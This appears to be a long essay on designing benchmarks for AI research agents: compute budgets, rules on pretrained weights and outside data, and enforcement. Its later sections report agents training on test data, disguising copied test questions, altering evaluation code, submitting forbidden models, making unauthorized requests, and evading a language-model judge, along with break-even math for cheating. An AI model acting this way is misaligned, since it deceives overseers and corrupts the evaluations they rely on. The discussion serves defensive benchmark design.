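A second approximation shows what such a budget can train. A standard language model needs about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much again, for a total of six. Training $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore costs

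$$C \approx 6ND.$$

A common rule of thumb for dividing compute between model size and training data is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting $D = 20N$ gives $C \approx 120N^2$, so $N \approx \sqrt{C/120}$.

| Budget | GPU-hours | FLOPs at 40% of peak | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes on one A100 | 0.67 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 50 million | 1.0 billion |
| 2 hours on one A100 | 2 | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ | 87 million | 1.7 billion |
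| 24 hours on eight A100s | 192 | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 850 million | 17 billion |
| 24 hours on 16 H100s | 384 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 billion | 43 billion |

The last budget is about 1,800 times the first in FLOPs but only 576 times in GPU-hours, because the H100 is faster.

These figures assume the whole budget goes into a single training run. An agent that spends half its time on planning, debugging and trial runs has only half the compute left for its final model. The 20-token rule also assumes training from scratch with plenty of data. The Munich language modeling task has about 900,000 training characters, so training on a billion tokens would take more than 1,100 passes through the same text. A 50-million-parameter model would overfit long before that, and the lack of text probably limits agents in this task more than the lack of compute.

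For fine-tuning, the model size is already fixed, so only $C \approx 6ND$ applies. Agents in *VibeTraining-Bench* start from a model with 9 billion parameters. Under the same assumptions, 24 hours on eight A100s would be enough to train it on about 1.6 billion tokens. In this benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned one run of 550 million tokens, about a third of that amount, which left time for evaluation.

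The assumption about speed is the most doubtful. OpenRSI, a research community preparing a benchmark for agents with thousands of GPUs, lists the six training runs that make up one sample task. The largest trains 2.5 billion parameters on 18.6 billion tokens, or about $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. That would take about 200 GPU-hours at 40% of an H100's peak speed, but OpenRSI lists 2,932. The same calculation puts the six runs at roughly 3% to 27% of peak. The listed hours may include other work, and the project is still a preview, but a factor of 15 is too large to ignore. Designers should time the starting baseline on their own hardware and use that speed instead of 40%.

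### Choosing the size

A budget should be long enough for an agent to learn from its experiments. If training and testing a model take 20 minutes and the agent needs five minutes to read the result and write the next version, a two-hour run has room for four complete attempts in sequence. The agent can correct an early mistake, but it can hardly test a series of ideas. If the same experiment took 50 minutes, the score would depend mostly on the agent's first guess. A designer who wants to measure how agents use feedback can extend the run or shorten each experiment by shrinking the dataset and model.

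The upper limit is usually the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that benchmarks that involve training are expensive by nature and that repeated runs multiply the bill. One of its examples is The Well, a scientific machine learning benchmark on which testing a single new architecture takes about 960 H100-hours. The total for a benchmark of research agents is

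$$\text{GPU-hours} = \text{agents} \times \text{tasks} \times \text{repeats} \times \text{GPUs} \times \text{hours}.$$

One attempt at all five tasks in *VibeTraining-Bench* takes up to 768 A100-hours. The researchers ran each of six agents once per task, which takes up to 4,608 A100-hours in total. Five runs per agent would take up to 23,040. In OpenRSI, a single run of one of the three sample tasks takes between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours. At $3 per hour, the largest would cost about $63,000, so few organizers could afford to repeat it. Runs of that size help show what agents can do with a large cluster, but one run per agent is a weak basis for ranking them.

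A pilot study can help find a budget between these limits. The organizers can give two or three strong agents several times the intended budget, record the hidden test score throughout, and see when it levels off. If all the agents reach their final score within the first tenth of the run, a shorter one would save money with little loss. If they are all still improving quickly at the end, the ranking may depend heavily on when the organizers happen to stop.

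### How rankings change with the budget

In *AutoResearchExam*, the ranking of two agents depended on the time budget. GPT-6 Astra often began with a strong solution and had the higher average score on the hidden tests for about the first three hours, after which Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it. A reader who saw only the two-hour scores would have picked the wrong agent for a day-long project, as would one who used only the 24-hour scores to pick an agent for a short job. The scaffold probably does not explain the result, because every model ran in the same one. Bespoke Labs also compared that scaffold with Claude Code and Codex, using two other models on five tasks, and the order of those two models stayed the same.

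Agents used the long window. About 79% of the runs by Muse Spark 1.3 still improved after 12 hours, as did about 76% of those by Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6. But the agents spent the time differently. In a sample of 200 rounds per model, 7% of Fable 5.1's rounds consisted only of adjusting the settings of an existing method, compared with 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fable 5.1 may have done more of its tuning privately between submissions, so these figures do not prove that it had more ideas.

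Part of the benefit of a long run is the information the agent gains from it. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons from earlier runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to agents in a short run of 200 turns. On 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's average score from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 for its full research run. The gain from the hint was therefore about 70% as large as the gain from the full run.

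*FML-bench* found a related pattern among the search strategies of six agents, all using GPT-5.4. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, made most of its progress early. The AI Scientist v2, which explores several branches of ideas, started slowly and gained more in the second half. After 100 steps they were practically tied, with average improvements of 0.192 and 0.193 on a normalized scale. A limit of 50 steps would probably have favored Autoresearch. Neither the number of tokens a run used nor its elapsed time was significantly associated with its result.

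FrontierML varies the budget directly, giving agents $10, $50 or $200 per task for compute and data. Its 21 tasks cover areas such as language model training, vision and computer use. (Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes an unrelated benchmark of the same name by Synthetic Sciences.) Agents may build on pretrained models, and in 28% of runs they trained new components for one or trained a new model from scratch. According to EconoTimes, the score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 45.4 on the smallest budget to 52.4 on the middle one and 58.8 on the largest. Each doubling of the budget added about three points, so the first additional $40 raised the score slightly more than the next $150 did.

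Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, also gives figures for a human researcher and an open-weight model. The human scored 56 with $10 and 66.1 with $200, while Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 25.5 to 29.6. Opus 5.5 gained more from the extra money than the human or Kimi did. Its deficit against the human shrank from 10.6 points to 7.3, and its lead over Kimi grew from 19.9 to 29.2. Opus 5.5 with $200 also outscored the human with $10, so a comparison between an agent and a person means little if their budgets differ.

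More money did not help as clearly in *RSIGym*. The researchers repeated four of their runs with $1,000 instead of $500. Three scores rose, two of them by less than three percentage points, and one fell by six. In the case where the score fell, Opus 5 spent $440 of the $500 and then $869 of the $1,000. With one run per setting, chance could account for most of these differences. A larger budget can also help only if the smaller one limited the agent, and the limit may have had little influence here, since none of the four runs used up its $1,000.

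### When agents leave part of the budget unspent

Agents don't always use their full budget. In the Munich benchmark, GPT 5.5 used 50.15% of its time on average, while the other six agents typically used all of it. Kampa and colleagues suspect that GPT 5.5 was trying to save tokens. It still finished third overall. It stopped earliest in segmentation, after 27 of the 80 minutes, and came fourth there. But it also used less than half of its time on tabular prediction, where it had the best average. Using the remaining time might have improved some of its scores, but these runs don't show by how much.

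Spending varied even more among agents in *RSIGym*. Across five tests with a combined budget of $2,500, GPT-6 Sol spent 6.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 spent 83.3%. GPT-6 Sol had the lowest overall score, and it submitted its systems for two of the tests without completing a single trial evaluation. Its low spending reflects a failure to check its work. But high spending did not guarantee success, since Opus 5 took first place while spending less than Opus 5.5. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Kimi K3 had the highest average after using 73 of the 96 hours available, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came fourth after using 87.

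When an agent stops before using its full compute budget, organizers who want to measure its ordinary behavior should accept the stop, since deciding when to stop is part of doing research. Those who want to measure what the agent can achieve should tell it how much compute remains and prompt it to continue until the budget is used up. Either approach is fair if every agent is treated the same way. Organizers should not raise a score to make up for unused compute, because nobody knows whether the agent would have used it well. It is best to publish the amount of compute each agent used next to its score.

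### Reporting several budgets

A curve of score against budget shows whether an agent improves quickly and then stalls or improves slowly and keeps going, which a single score cannot show. It also lets readers look up the budget closest to their own. *RE-Bench* found that human experts trailed the best agents with two hours per task but narrowly led with eight. Extra budget can also go into more attempts instead of a longer one, and the effects may differ. Chan and colleagues tested these separately in 2024, varying the number of attempts in one experiment and the available compute in another.

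The way to get a curve with the least compute is to save the agent's best model at fixed times during one long run, so that the scores at two and eight hours require no additional training. But these scores differ somewhat from those the agent would have reached under limits of two and eight hours. An agent told it has 24 hours may begin with slow preparations, or start a training job that produces a usable model only at the end. Separate runs with announced limits, as in FrontierML, avoid this problem. The extra compute is moderate if the budgets are far apart. For example, adding runs of two and eight hours to a 24-hour run raises the total to 34 hours, an increase of about 40%.

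At each point, the curve should show the hidden test score of the model that the agent would have chosen based on validation scores. The curve can fall when an agent overfits the validation data, and one curve in *AutoResearchExam* does fall. Showing only validation scores would hide this. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest validation score on the command-line tasks but scored only 13.5% on the hidden test, compared with 22.4% for Kimi K3.

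Bespoke Labs reduces each curve to a single number, the area under it:

$$\mathrm{AUARC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \frac{\Delta t_i}{T}$$

Here $r_i$ is the hidden test score that the agent held during interval $i$, $\Delta t_i$ is the length of that interval, and $T$ is the total time. Scores use a common scale, where a trivial solution gets about 0 and a strong reference solution typically gets 0.5. The result is the agent's average score over the whole run, so an early improvement counts for more than a late one.

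The time-averaged score still depends on the length of the run. Suppose that agent A reaches 0.5 after two hours and never improves, while agent B scores 0 for 12 hours and then reaches 0.8. Over 24 hours, A gets $0.5 \times 22/24 = 0.46$ and B gets $0.8 \times 12/24 = 0.40$, so A wins even though B has the better model at the end. Over 48 hours, A gets 0.48 and B gets 0.60, so B wins. The real results were also sensitive to run length. Fable 5.1 overtook Astra in current score after about three hours, but by hour 22 the area under its curve was only slightly larger.

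The area under the curve is a sensible measure if early results are useful, for example when other people are waiting to use the model. If only the finished model matters, the final score is better. Either way, the organizers should choose the main measure and budget before they see any results. Otherwise, they could pick the point on the curve where their preferred agent leads.

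## Writing the rule on pretrained weights and outside data

An instruction to train "from scratch" sets how a model's weights start but doesn't limit the data used to train it. DINOv3 is a family of image networks that Meta released in August 2025. AlphaNeural, a website with a copy of the model card, lists the largest network as "trained from scratch" because its 7 billion parameters started at random values. That network then learned from about 1.7 billion web images, whereas an agent that trains from scratch in the Munich image classification task has 100,000 small images.

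A better definition for a benchmark is that the submitted model learned everything during the run, from data the rules allow. This also covers models without random starting weights. In the Munich tabular task, GPT 5.5 blended a neural network with a decision-tree model and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which stores the training rows and looks up the most similar ones. All three learned only from the supplied table, so the blend is legitimate.

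### Precedents

Organizers of contests for people faced the same problem. The Pascal VOC image recognition contests, which ran from 2005 to 2012, had separate competitions for methods that learned only from the supplied images and methods that could use any data except the test images. BabyLM, a language modeling contest that began in 2023, instead limits training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a child has heard by the early teens. A word limit alone does not restrict the source of the text, so teaching material written by a large model would count the same as ordinary conversation.

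The most detailed precedent is *Cramming*, in which Geiping and Goldstein (2022) asked how good a language model one person could train on a single GPU in one day. Their target was BERT, a Google model from 2018. The smallest of their three setups could perform at most 5 × 10¹⁸ operations in a day, less than 1% of the maximum for BERT's original training run. Even so, their models often came close to BERT on a standard set of language tests and sometimes beat it.

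Geiping and Goldstein banned existing pretrained models from every part of the process, not just the starting weights. They allowed any raw text except data from the final tests. Downloading and cleaning the text did not count against the 24 hours, and neither did fine-tuning for each test. They limited fine-tuning to five epochs, with the same settings throughout. These rules also address most of the borderline cases for research agents.

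### Tokenizers and word vectors

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by counting which combinations of letters are common in a large body of text, so it records something about spelling and frequency but very little about meaning. Geiping and Goldstein let anyone build a tokenizer on ordinary processors without counting that time toward the limit. They built their own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 32,768 entries, from the training text.

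A benchmark can also supply a tokenizer that someone else built. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this in a task that gives agents 12 hours on four GB300 GPUs to train a language model. The agents receive no pretrained weights, only 8 million web documents already split into tokens with the tokenizer of the language model Qwen3. The score is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. Since perplexity depends on the size of the tokens, a fair comparison here requires a fixed tokenizer. If the score is in bits per byte, agents can safely build their own tokenizer from the supplied text.

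The ban should cover word vectors, which are lists of numbers, learned from large amounts of text, that place words with similar meanings close together. They are in effect the first layer of a pretrained network. In the Munich news task, a classifier using them would represent "goalkeeper" as similar to "striker" before it had trained on any labeled articles. Geiping and Goldstein allow word vectors only if the time spent learning them counts toward the limit. Word statistics computed from the supplied articles are fine, and GPT 5.5's winning entry in the news task used them alongside a network that processes individual characters.

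### Distillation from another model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can start from random weights, so a rule that only forbids loading pretrained weights does not prevent distillation. Geiping and Goldstein exclude distillation because it answers questions about "compression and transfer of already processed information". For the same reason, they don't allow a large model to select the training text. The new model would not train on the large model's outputs, but it would still benefit from text selected using what the large model had learned.

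Distillation can also happen through ordinary text. Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, trained small language models on traces from coding agents, which are records of the agents' commands and edits. The smallest model, with 22.8 million parameters not counting its vocabulary, solved 3 of 91 real software repair tasks, and a model with 905 million parameters solved 34. The models learned to imitate what other models had written, so Chai's description of them as trained from scratch with "no teacher" is right only in the narrow sense that no larger model was running during training. The result is informative about how much a small model can learn from good examples, but a ban on outside models should also cover such traces.

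There is little reason to forbid distillation from a teacher that the agent trains during the run on the supplied data. For example, an agent might train five networks and then distill them into one that runs faster. This brings in no outside knowledge, and training the teachers counts against the agent's compute budget.

Some tasks need a wider ban because they test a particular method. In another task, Zhou and colleagues ask agents to improve a coding model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. They prohibit distillation and all supervised fine-tuning, since either could raise the score without a working reinforcement learning system. They also switched off a supervised part of the human baseline's loss so that the baseline followed the same rule.

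### Data that the agent writes

A research agent is itself a large pretrained model, so it can generate training data from what it already knows, a problem that older contests for people did not have. In the news task, it could write thousands of labeled headlines. In the Shakespeare task, it could write out scenes from memory that are not in the supplied file. Both would be distillation with the agent as teacher, and a ban on internet access would not stop either.

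For a test of training from scratch, the simplest solution is to forbid training on any text or labels that the agent composes. Programs that transform the supplied data or simulate new data, such as a generator of artificial time series, should still be allowed. The distinction is sometimes hard to apply because an agent can put facts into its code. For example, a list of 5,000 football players with the label "Sports" is training data even when it is written as code, whereas a function that mirrors an image is a technique. Organizers could require that any table of values above a few kilobytes be computed from the supplied data. This would still allow a short list of keywords, but such a list could add only a little.

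In fine-tuning benchmarks, writing good examples is often part of the skill being tested. Agents in *VibeTraining-Bench* start with a pool of public datasets that they may filter, reweight and transform. They may also construct new examples from "permitted workspace materials", but they can't retrieve outside data during the run. This wording is imprecise, because an agent that rewrites a supplied example also draws on its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues set a more precise rule for a task in which agents continue the pretraining of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Agents may train the model only on the supplied text and text the model itself generates, which rules out text written by the agent.

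### Extra labels and validation data

A ban on outside data should cover new labels for images that the benchmark already supplies. The Pascal VOC segmentation dataset has 1,464 training images with official labels. Kampa and colleagues note that nearly all published results use a larger training set with labels from SBD, a separate project. Some SBD images are also in the VOC validation set, so an agent that trained on all of SBD would be training on some of the images used to score it.

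The rule also has to state whether agents may train on the validation set. In the Munich forecasting task, Kimi K2.6 produced the best single run by training on the training and validation data combined. That gave it 16 months of readings instead of 12, and the extra four were the closest to the test period. The agent also changed the loss function, which Kampa and colleagues credit with much of the gain.

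Training on both sets was reasonable because the score came from a separate test set, and practitioners often retrain on all their data once they have chosen a design. Doing the same would be cheating in the four Munich tasks that use validation data for the official score. Permission to use "the supplied data" is therefore too loose for a benchmark with both kinds of task. The instructions should name the files the agent may train on for each task.

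### Recipes from the web and from memory

A model trained with a recipe that the agent found online still counts as trained from scratch, because the recipe contains no learned weights. Some organizers block web access anyway, as Zhou and colleagues do to keep agents from copying existing solutions. The rule should also cover software packages, because some machine learning libraries include pretrained models or download them automatically.

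If agents can use the web, a strict ban on outputs from other models is impractical. When Geiping and Goldstein wrote their rules in December 2022, people had written most of the text online. Recent web text includes a lot of language model output, and an agent cannot remove all of it. Organizers can ban datasets built from a model's outputs and accept that ordinary web pages will contain some, or they can supply older text. Zhou and colleagues provide documents from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection.

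No rule can remove what the agent learned from papers, course notes and code during its own pretraining. Kampa and colleagues suspect that agents do better in areas their training data covered well, such as text and image classification, than in rarer ones such as graph learning.

The agent's memory becomes more of a problem as a benchmark ages. The Munich paper lists the winning recipe for each task, including the loss function and regularization strength that worked best in forecasting. A language model trained after May 2026 may remember these recipes. Its score would still show how well it can do on this task, but would be a poor predictor of how well it would do on an unfamiliar one. Organizers can reduce this advantage by replacing some of the datasets from time to time and keeping the new ones private until the runs are over.

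### Wording for a strict rule

A rule for agents that covers these cases could read as follows:

> Everything your final model has learned must come from the files listed as training data, through computation during this run. Do not load pretrained weights, word vectors or other learned values, including any that come with installed libraries. Do not train on text, labels or scores from a model that you did not train in this run, and do not write training examples yourself. You may write programs that transform the training data or simulate new data. Use the validation files to compare models, and train on them only where the task description allows it.

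The wording is longer than "no pretrained weights", but it leaves an honest agent less to guess. A disqualification is also easier to defend if the instructions prohibited what the agent did.

### From supplied data only to anything public

Organizers who want to measure something else can relax the rule in stages. The levels below all forbid training on the test data.

| Level | Starting weights | Training data | Web | What the score tests |
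|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Random | Supplied | Closed | Building and training a model from what the agent already knows |
| Open reading | Random | Supplied or public, but not made with other models | Open, without trained models | Finding good recipes and data and putting them to use |
| Shared weights | The same supplied model for everyone | Supplied | Closed | Adapting a given model |
| Shared weights, open web | The same supplied model for everyone | Any | Open | Finding or making data to adapt a given model |
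| Anything public | Any | Any | Open | Getting the best result |

Six of the seven Munich tasks are sealed, as is the language modeling task by Zhou and colleagues. *PostTrainBench* gives every agent the same base models but allows web access. FrontierML comes close to the last level because agents may build on other pretrained models.

PreTrainBench, which appeared in December 2026, combines random starting weights with open internet access. Agents have 24 hours on 16 H100s, and the best one averaged 35.6 on a scale that also includes models built by people. Agents in PreTrainBench can look up the newest published recipe, whereas those in a sealed task must choose an architecture and a learning rate from memory. Some critics object that this makes the task a search for recipes, which is partly true, but human researchers also begin by reading what others have done. Although both sets of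 rules use the word "scratch", the scores are not comparable, so each level needs its own ranking, as in the Pascal VOC contests.

Organizers can test data selection without giving agents web access by supplying more data than an agent can use. In the task with the Llama model, Zhou and colleagues provide about 700 billion tokens of educational text, mathematics, code and conversation, far more than the model can process in 12 hours. The agent must use some of that time to run small experiments that help it choose which parts to train on. This is a good compromise for organizers who want to test data selection but also want every agent to have the same sources.

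### When pretraining data overlaps with the test

At any level that allows pretrained weights, the pretrained model may already have been trained on the test data. For example, TinyImageNet, the dataset in the Munich image classification task, is a reduced subset of ImageNet, which developers have used to pretrain image networks for more than a decade. TinyImageNet's pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, while a typical ImageNet network trains on pictures of 224 by 224, with about 12 times as many pixels. Such a network may therefore have trained on the scoring images at higher resolution, with their labels.

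The effect on the score depends on how many images overlap. If a fraction $f$ of the scoring images was in the pretraining data, and the model labels a share $a_s$ of seen images and $a_u$ of unseen images correctly, its accuracy is

$$a = f a_s + (1 - f) a_u$$

and the overlap raises the score by $f(a_s - a_u)$. Suppose that a model gets 95% of seen images right and 80% of unseen ones. If half of the scoring images overlap, it will score 87.5%, or 7.5 points more than it deserves. These accuracies are invented, and the real $f$ depends on which part of ImageNet the scoring images came from.

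Organizers can measure $f$ when the pretraining data is public. They have to shrink the ImageNet images first and then look for close matches, because shrinking an image changes its bytes and a direct file comparison would miss the copy. The standard ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images and TinyImageNet has 10,000 scoring images, which makes about 13 billion pairs. Each small image has 12,288 numbers, so a simple comparison of all pairs takes about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, roughly what an A100 can do in one second at peak speed. Loading and shrinking the images would take much longer. This test could miss a different crop of the same photograph, and finding those crops requires a network trained to detect copies.

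ImageNet and TinyImageNet share categories as well as images, so removing duplicate images would not solve the whole problem. ImageNet has on average about 1,280 training images per category, compared with 500 in TinyImageNet. An agent with an ImageNet classifier could enlarge TinyImageNet's images, keep only the outputs for the matching categories and submit the predictions without training anything. Designers who allow pretrained weights should choose images and categories that the pretrained model has not learned, or at least treat the score as a measure of adaptation to familiar material.

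### The DINOv3 exception

The Munich ban on pretrained weights has one exception, the segmentation task, for which the harness supplies two DINOv3 networks, ConvNeXt Tiny and ViT-S, as backbones. A backbone turns an image into general-purpose features, and a decoder turns those features into a label for each pixel. Agents may use one backbone, both or neither, and they design the decoder themselves.

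Kampa and colleagues justify the exception by the 80-minute limit, but the shortage of labeled images is probably just as serious, and a longer run would not fix it. The shared weights help with both problems but bring in knowledge that the other tasks exclude. According to the model card, Meta distilled both backbones from the 7-billion-parameter network, and Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* describes distillation as the normal way to produce the smaller models.

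The available evidence suggests that Pascal VOC, the dataset on which the agents are scored, had an indirect influence on DINOv3's training. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports that Meta selected the main training set of 1,689 million images from a pool of about 17 billion. Meta also retrieved images resembling those in existing datasets and added a few datasets whole, including ImageNet but not VOC.

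The retrieval step followed the method of the previous model, DINOv2. *DINOv2* (2023) lists VOC 2012 among the datasets used to find similar images and to evaluate the model, but not among those included directly. According to *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), the 1,464 VOC segmentation images led to 10.14 million similar ones, of which Meta kept 1 million. That is about 0.7% of the 142 million images in the final set. Meta probably used VOC in the same way for DINOv3, in which case part of the training data consists of images chosen because they look like VOC images.

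VOC also helped to shape the training method. *Meta's DINOv3 gets an updated loss term and improved vision performance* describes how the team periodically froze the network during training, trained a single linear layer to segment VOC images, and recorded the mIoU. Segmentation got worse as training went on, so the team added a new term to the loss to prevent this. The backbone never learned from the VOC labels, but an agent that receives these weights still starts with a model tuned in part to do well on VOC.

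None of this favors one agent over another, since all of them had the same two backbones, but it does affect how far the results apply to other data. The best average of 0.832 mIoU may be higher than the same agent would reach with the same backbones on microscope images, for example. Much of the score is also due to Meta's pretrained backbone, which the winning entry left frozen, adding a small decoder and the averaging over mirrored images. A cleaner version of the task would use a segmentation dataset published after the backbones, which could not have influenced their training.

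The segmentation task tests adaptation and the other six test training from scratch, so an average over all seven mixes two abilities. For readers interested in training from scratch, the average without segmentation is more informative. Recalculated from the published averages for those six tasks, the improvement over the starting baselines is 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, 30.3% for GPT 5.5, 29.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 29.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. This moves GPT 5.5 ahead of Sonnet 4.6 into second place and leaves the rest of the Munich ranking unchanged, though the half-point gap between the two is too small to show that either is better.

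## Enforcing the rules

An agent may forget a rule halfway through a long run, or break it because that raises the score. Organizers therefore need to block the violations they can and be able to detect the rest. They have to set up most of these safeguards before the agent starts.

### Before the run

The first measure is network isolation, which keeps an agent from downloading trained models or published solutions and from sending work to outside computers. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, leaves the internet open, and its *Leaderboard Integrity Update* names solutions found online as the most common loophole. The drawback of isolation is that agents can't look anything up. Isolation can also rarely be complete, because the agent has to reach its own language model. Organizers can send requests to that model through a relay that holds the credentials and accepts calls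 to only one model. Such a relay would probably have prevented Claude Opus 5's unauthorized requests in *RSIGym*.

Organizers can also start every run from a fixed software image, a frozen copy of the operating system and libraries. This keeps out packages that contain pretrained weights, provided the organizers have checked the ones they install, but agents can't use a library the organizers left out. As a compromise, *PostTrainBench* lets agents install packages for experiments but requires the final model to run in the original environment.

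Read-only scoring code is meant to stop an agent from rewriting the test. In an early trial of *PostTrainBench*, an agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its score. File permissions alone are weak protection on a machine that the agent largely controls, so the official score should come from a clean copy of the code run elsewhere. Bespoke Labs grades every submission in a fresh environment, separate from the one where the agent works, though this takes extra time and computing power.

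Freezing the evaluator's code also preserves its mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of software repair, are broken. Designers should run several correct solutions through the evaluator before they freeze it.

A hidden test set prevents agents from training on the scoring examples or picking whichever model happens to do best on them. The files must be somewhere the agent can't reach, so the organizers have to do the final scoring themselves and withhold some data that agents could have used. Examples from a public dataset are never fully hidden, because the agent's language model may have learned them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce original human-written bug fixes from that benchmark.

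A hard timer keeps all agents to the same limit. It has to run outside the agent's control and end every process, including background training jobs. It can also destroy a nearly finished model, so agents need a way to see how much time is left. In one ten-hour *PostTrainBench* run, Claude Opus 4.5 lost a training job after almost six hours. The agent then checked the remaining time, cut its data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, and still submitted a working model.

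### After the run

Logs alone don't stop an agent from breaking the rules, but evaluators need them to prove or rule out a breach. Kampa and colleagues keep each agent's output, its sequence of tool calls and snapshots of its files, and use them to check rules such as the internet ban. The logs should be stored where the agent can't edit them. Reading the records of 245 runs takes far more work than storing them.

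Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail, including leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For research agents, the second score could cover only the tasks on which reviewers found no rule violations by any agent.

After a run, reviewers look for problems that the earlier measures missed, such as test questions in the training data. Bespoke Labs uses an AI agent to inspect both the tasks and the completed runs. Terminal-Bench plans to run a judge over every passing attempt, let submitters challenge its findings, and publish the judge so that they can check their work before submitting. Publishing the judge makes its decisions easier to contest, but a dishonest submitter could keep revising until the judge finds nothing. Reviewers should also inspect the scaffold, because submitters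 can cheat too, for example by giving the agent hints about particular tasks.

The last and most demanding measure is to rerun the submitted training code in a clean environment, using only the permitted data and starting weights. If the agent submitted someone else's model or exceeded the time limit, the code will not reproduce the score. Retraining can take as much GPU time as the original runs. It also requires agents to submit one program that covers the whole process, which is awkward if they built the final model in many small steps.

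When organizers retrain an entry to check its score, they need a tolerance based on repeated runs, because the same code rarely gives identical scores twice. Retraining doesn't detect test questions copied into the code, since the second run would train on them again. If compute is limited, it makes sense to retrain only the top entries and a random sample of the others.

### The breaches in PostTrainBench

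*PostTrainBench* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account of what agents do when the rules are strict but the environment is open. For its ten hours on one H100, an agent gets unrestricted internet access and one of four base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B. It receives no starter code or training data. The seven target tests are:

- AIME 2025, competition mathematics
- GSM8K, school mathematics
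- GPQA, graduate-level science
- HumanEval, short programming problems
- BFCL, function calling
- the creative writing part of Arena-Hard
- an easier version of HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations

Agents may not train on test data, change the evaluation code or fine-tune any model except the one supplied. A language-model judge, GPT-5.1 Codex running in Codex CLI, reads the code from each run and returns one verdict on test data and another on forbidden models. A run that fails either check is given the base model's score.

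In an audit of newly tested agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags, spread over five agents.

| Agent | Runs | Contamination flags | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 12 | 8 on HumanEval |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84 at each of two effort settings | 1 substantive | Not specified |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28 | Not reported separately | Four different tests |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28 | Not reported separately | GPQA and BFCL |
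| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 0 | None |

About ten flags remain for Kimi, MiniMax and a fifth agent. In some runs the agent trained directly on the test set, and in others it presented test questions as newly written examples. In one case Opus 4.6 tried to disguise the copying. Agents also studied the test and wrote training data to match it, or used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test. Kimi K2.5 once submitted the developers' finished model after its own training attempts had failed, and openly stated this in its code.

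*PostTrainBench* links ability to rule-breaking because Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags. The evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, and Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as Kimi or MiniMax, so it had more chances to be flagged. Its flags were also concentrated in HumanEval. The judge flagged none of its three HumanEval runs that used SmolLM3, but if each flag belongs to a different run, eight of the other nine were contaminated.

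Some breaches were probably mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on function-calling test data with three of the four base models, but the public dataset labels that data as a training set, and the agent often missed that it was the test data. The organizers are right to remove these scores, because they are inflated whatever the agent intended, but one sentence in the instructions could have prevented the error. Resetting flagged runs to about 1.5% may explain much of the wide spread in this agent's function-calling scores.

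In another run, the same agent noted early on that it was not allowed to use a supplied OpenAI account to produce training data. About four and a half hours later it did so anyway, probably because the restriction had dropped out of its working memory. The account was supplied because two of the tests need a language model to grade answers. A grading service that accepts only the trained model's answers would remove the need to give the agent an account.

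### What the penalty achieves

Falling back to the base model's score is simple, and it is better than dropping the run, which would let an agent breach the rules on its hardest tasks and keep only its best results. But as a deterrent it is mild. Suppose an agent can either train honestly and average 23.2%, the best result in March, or submit the developers' finished models, which average 51.1%. If the judge catches a fraction $d$ of the substitutions and replaces them with the base average of 7.5%, the two strategies break even when

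$$51.1(1-d) + 7.5d = 23.2,$$

which gives $d = 0.64$. Below that detection rate, cheating has the higher expected score. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports the same kinds of breach but raises the best honest average to 27.9%, which lowers the break-even rate to 53%.

The fallback to the base model's score can even help an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 5.0% on the medical test, while the untouched base models averaged 9.5%, so disqualification would have raised its score. *PostTrainBench*'s website also shows the base score when a model is missing or the evaluation fails, so a crash and a breach get the same score. Organizers should publish each agent's breach rate next to its score. A harsher penalty is fair only if the judge rarely flags agents that followed the rules.

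### Checking the judge

*PostTrainBench* acknowledges that its judge can err in both directions but doesn't measure how often. The judge's instructions leave room for disagreement because they forbid unclear overlap between training and test data, but also tell the judge to report no contamination if the arguments against contamination are stronger. The judge examines code, so it can miss a breach that leaves no trace there. Neither of its verdicts covers misuse of the OpenAI account.

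To measure the judge's error rates, people can read the full logs of a random sample of runs, some flagged and some not, without knowing the judge's verdict or the agent's name. Organizers can also plant known breaches in copies of clean runs and count how many the judge finds. Planted breaches may be easier to spot than real ones, so this probably overestimates the share of real breaches the judge would find. A second judge from another developer would help show whether a judge is lenient toward agents built on its own developer's models.

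The error rates matter for how readers interpret the counts. If the judge catches a share $s$ of real breaches and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest runs, and it flags a share $r$ of all runs, the true breach rate is

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

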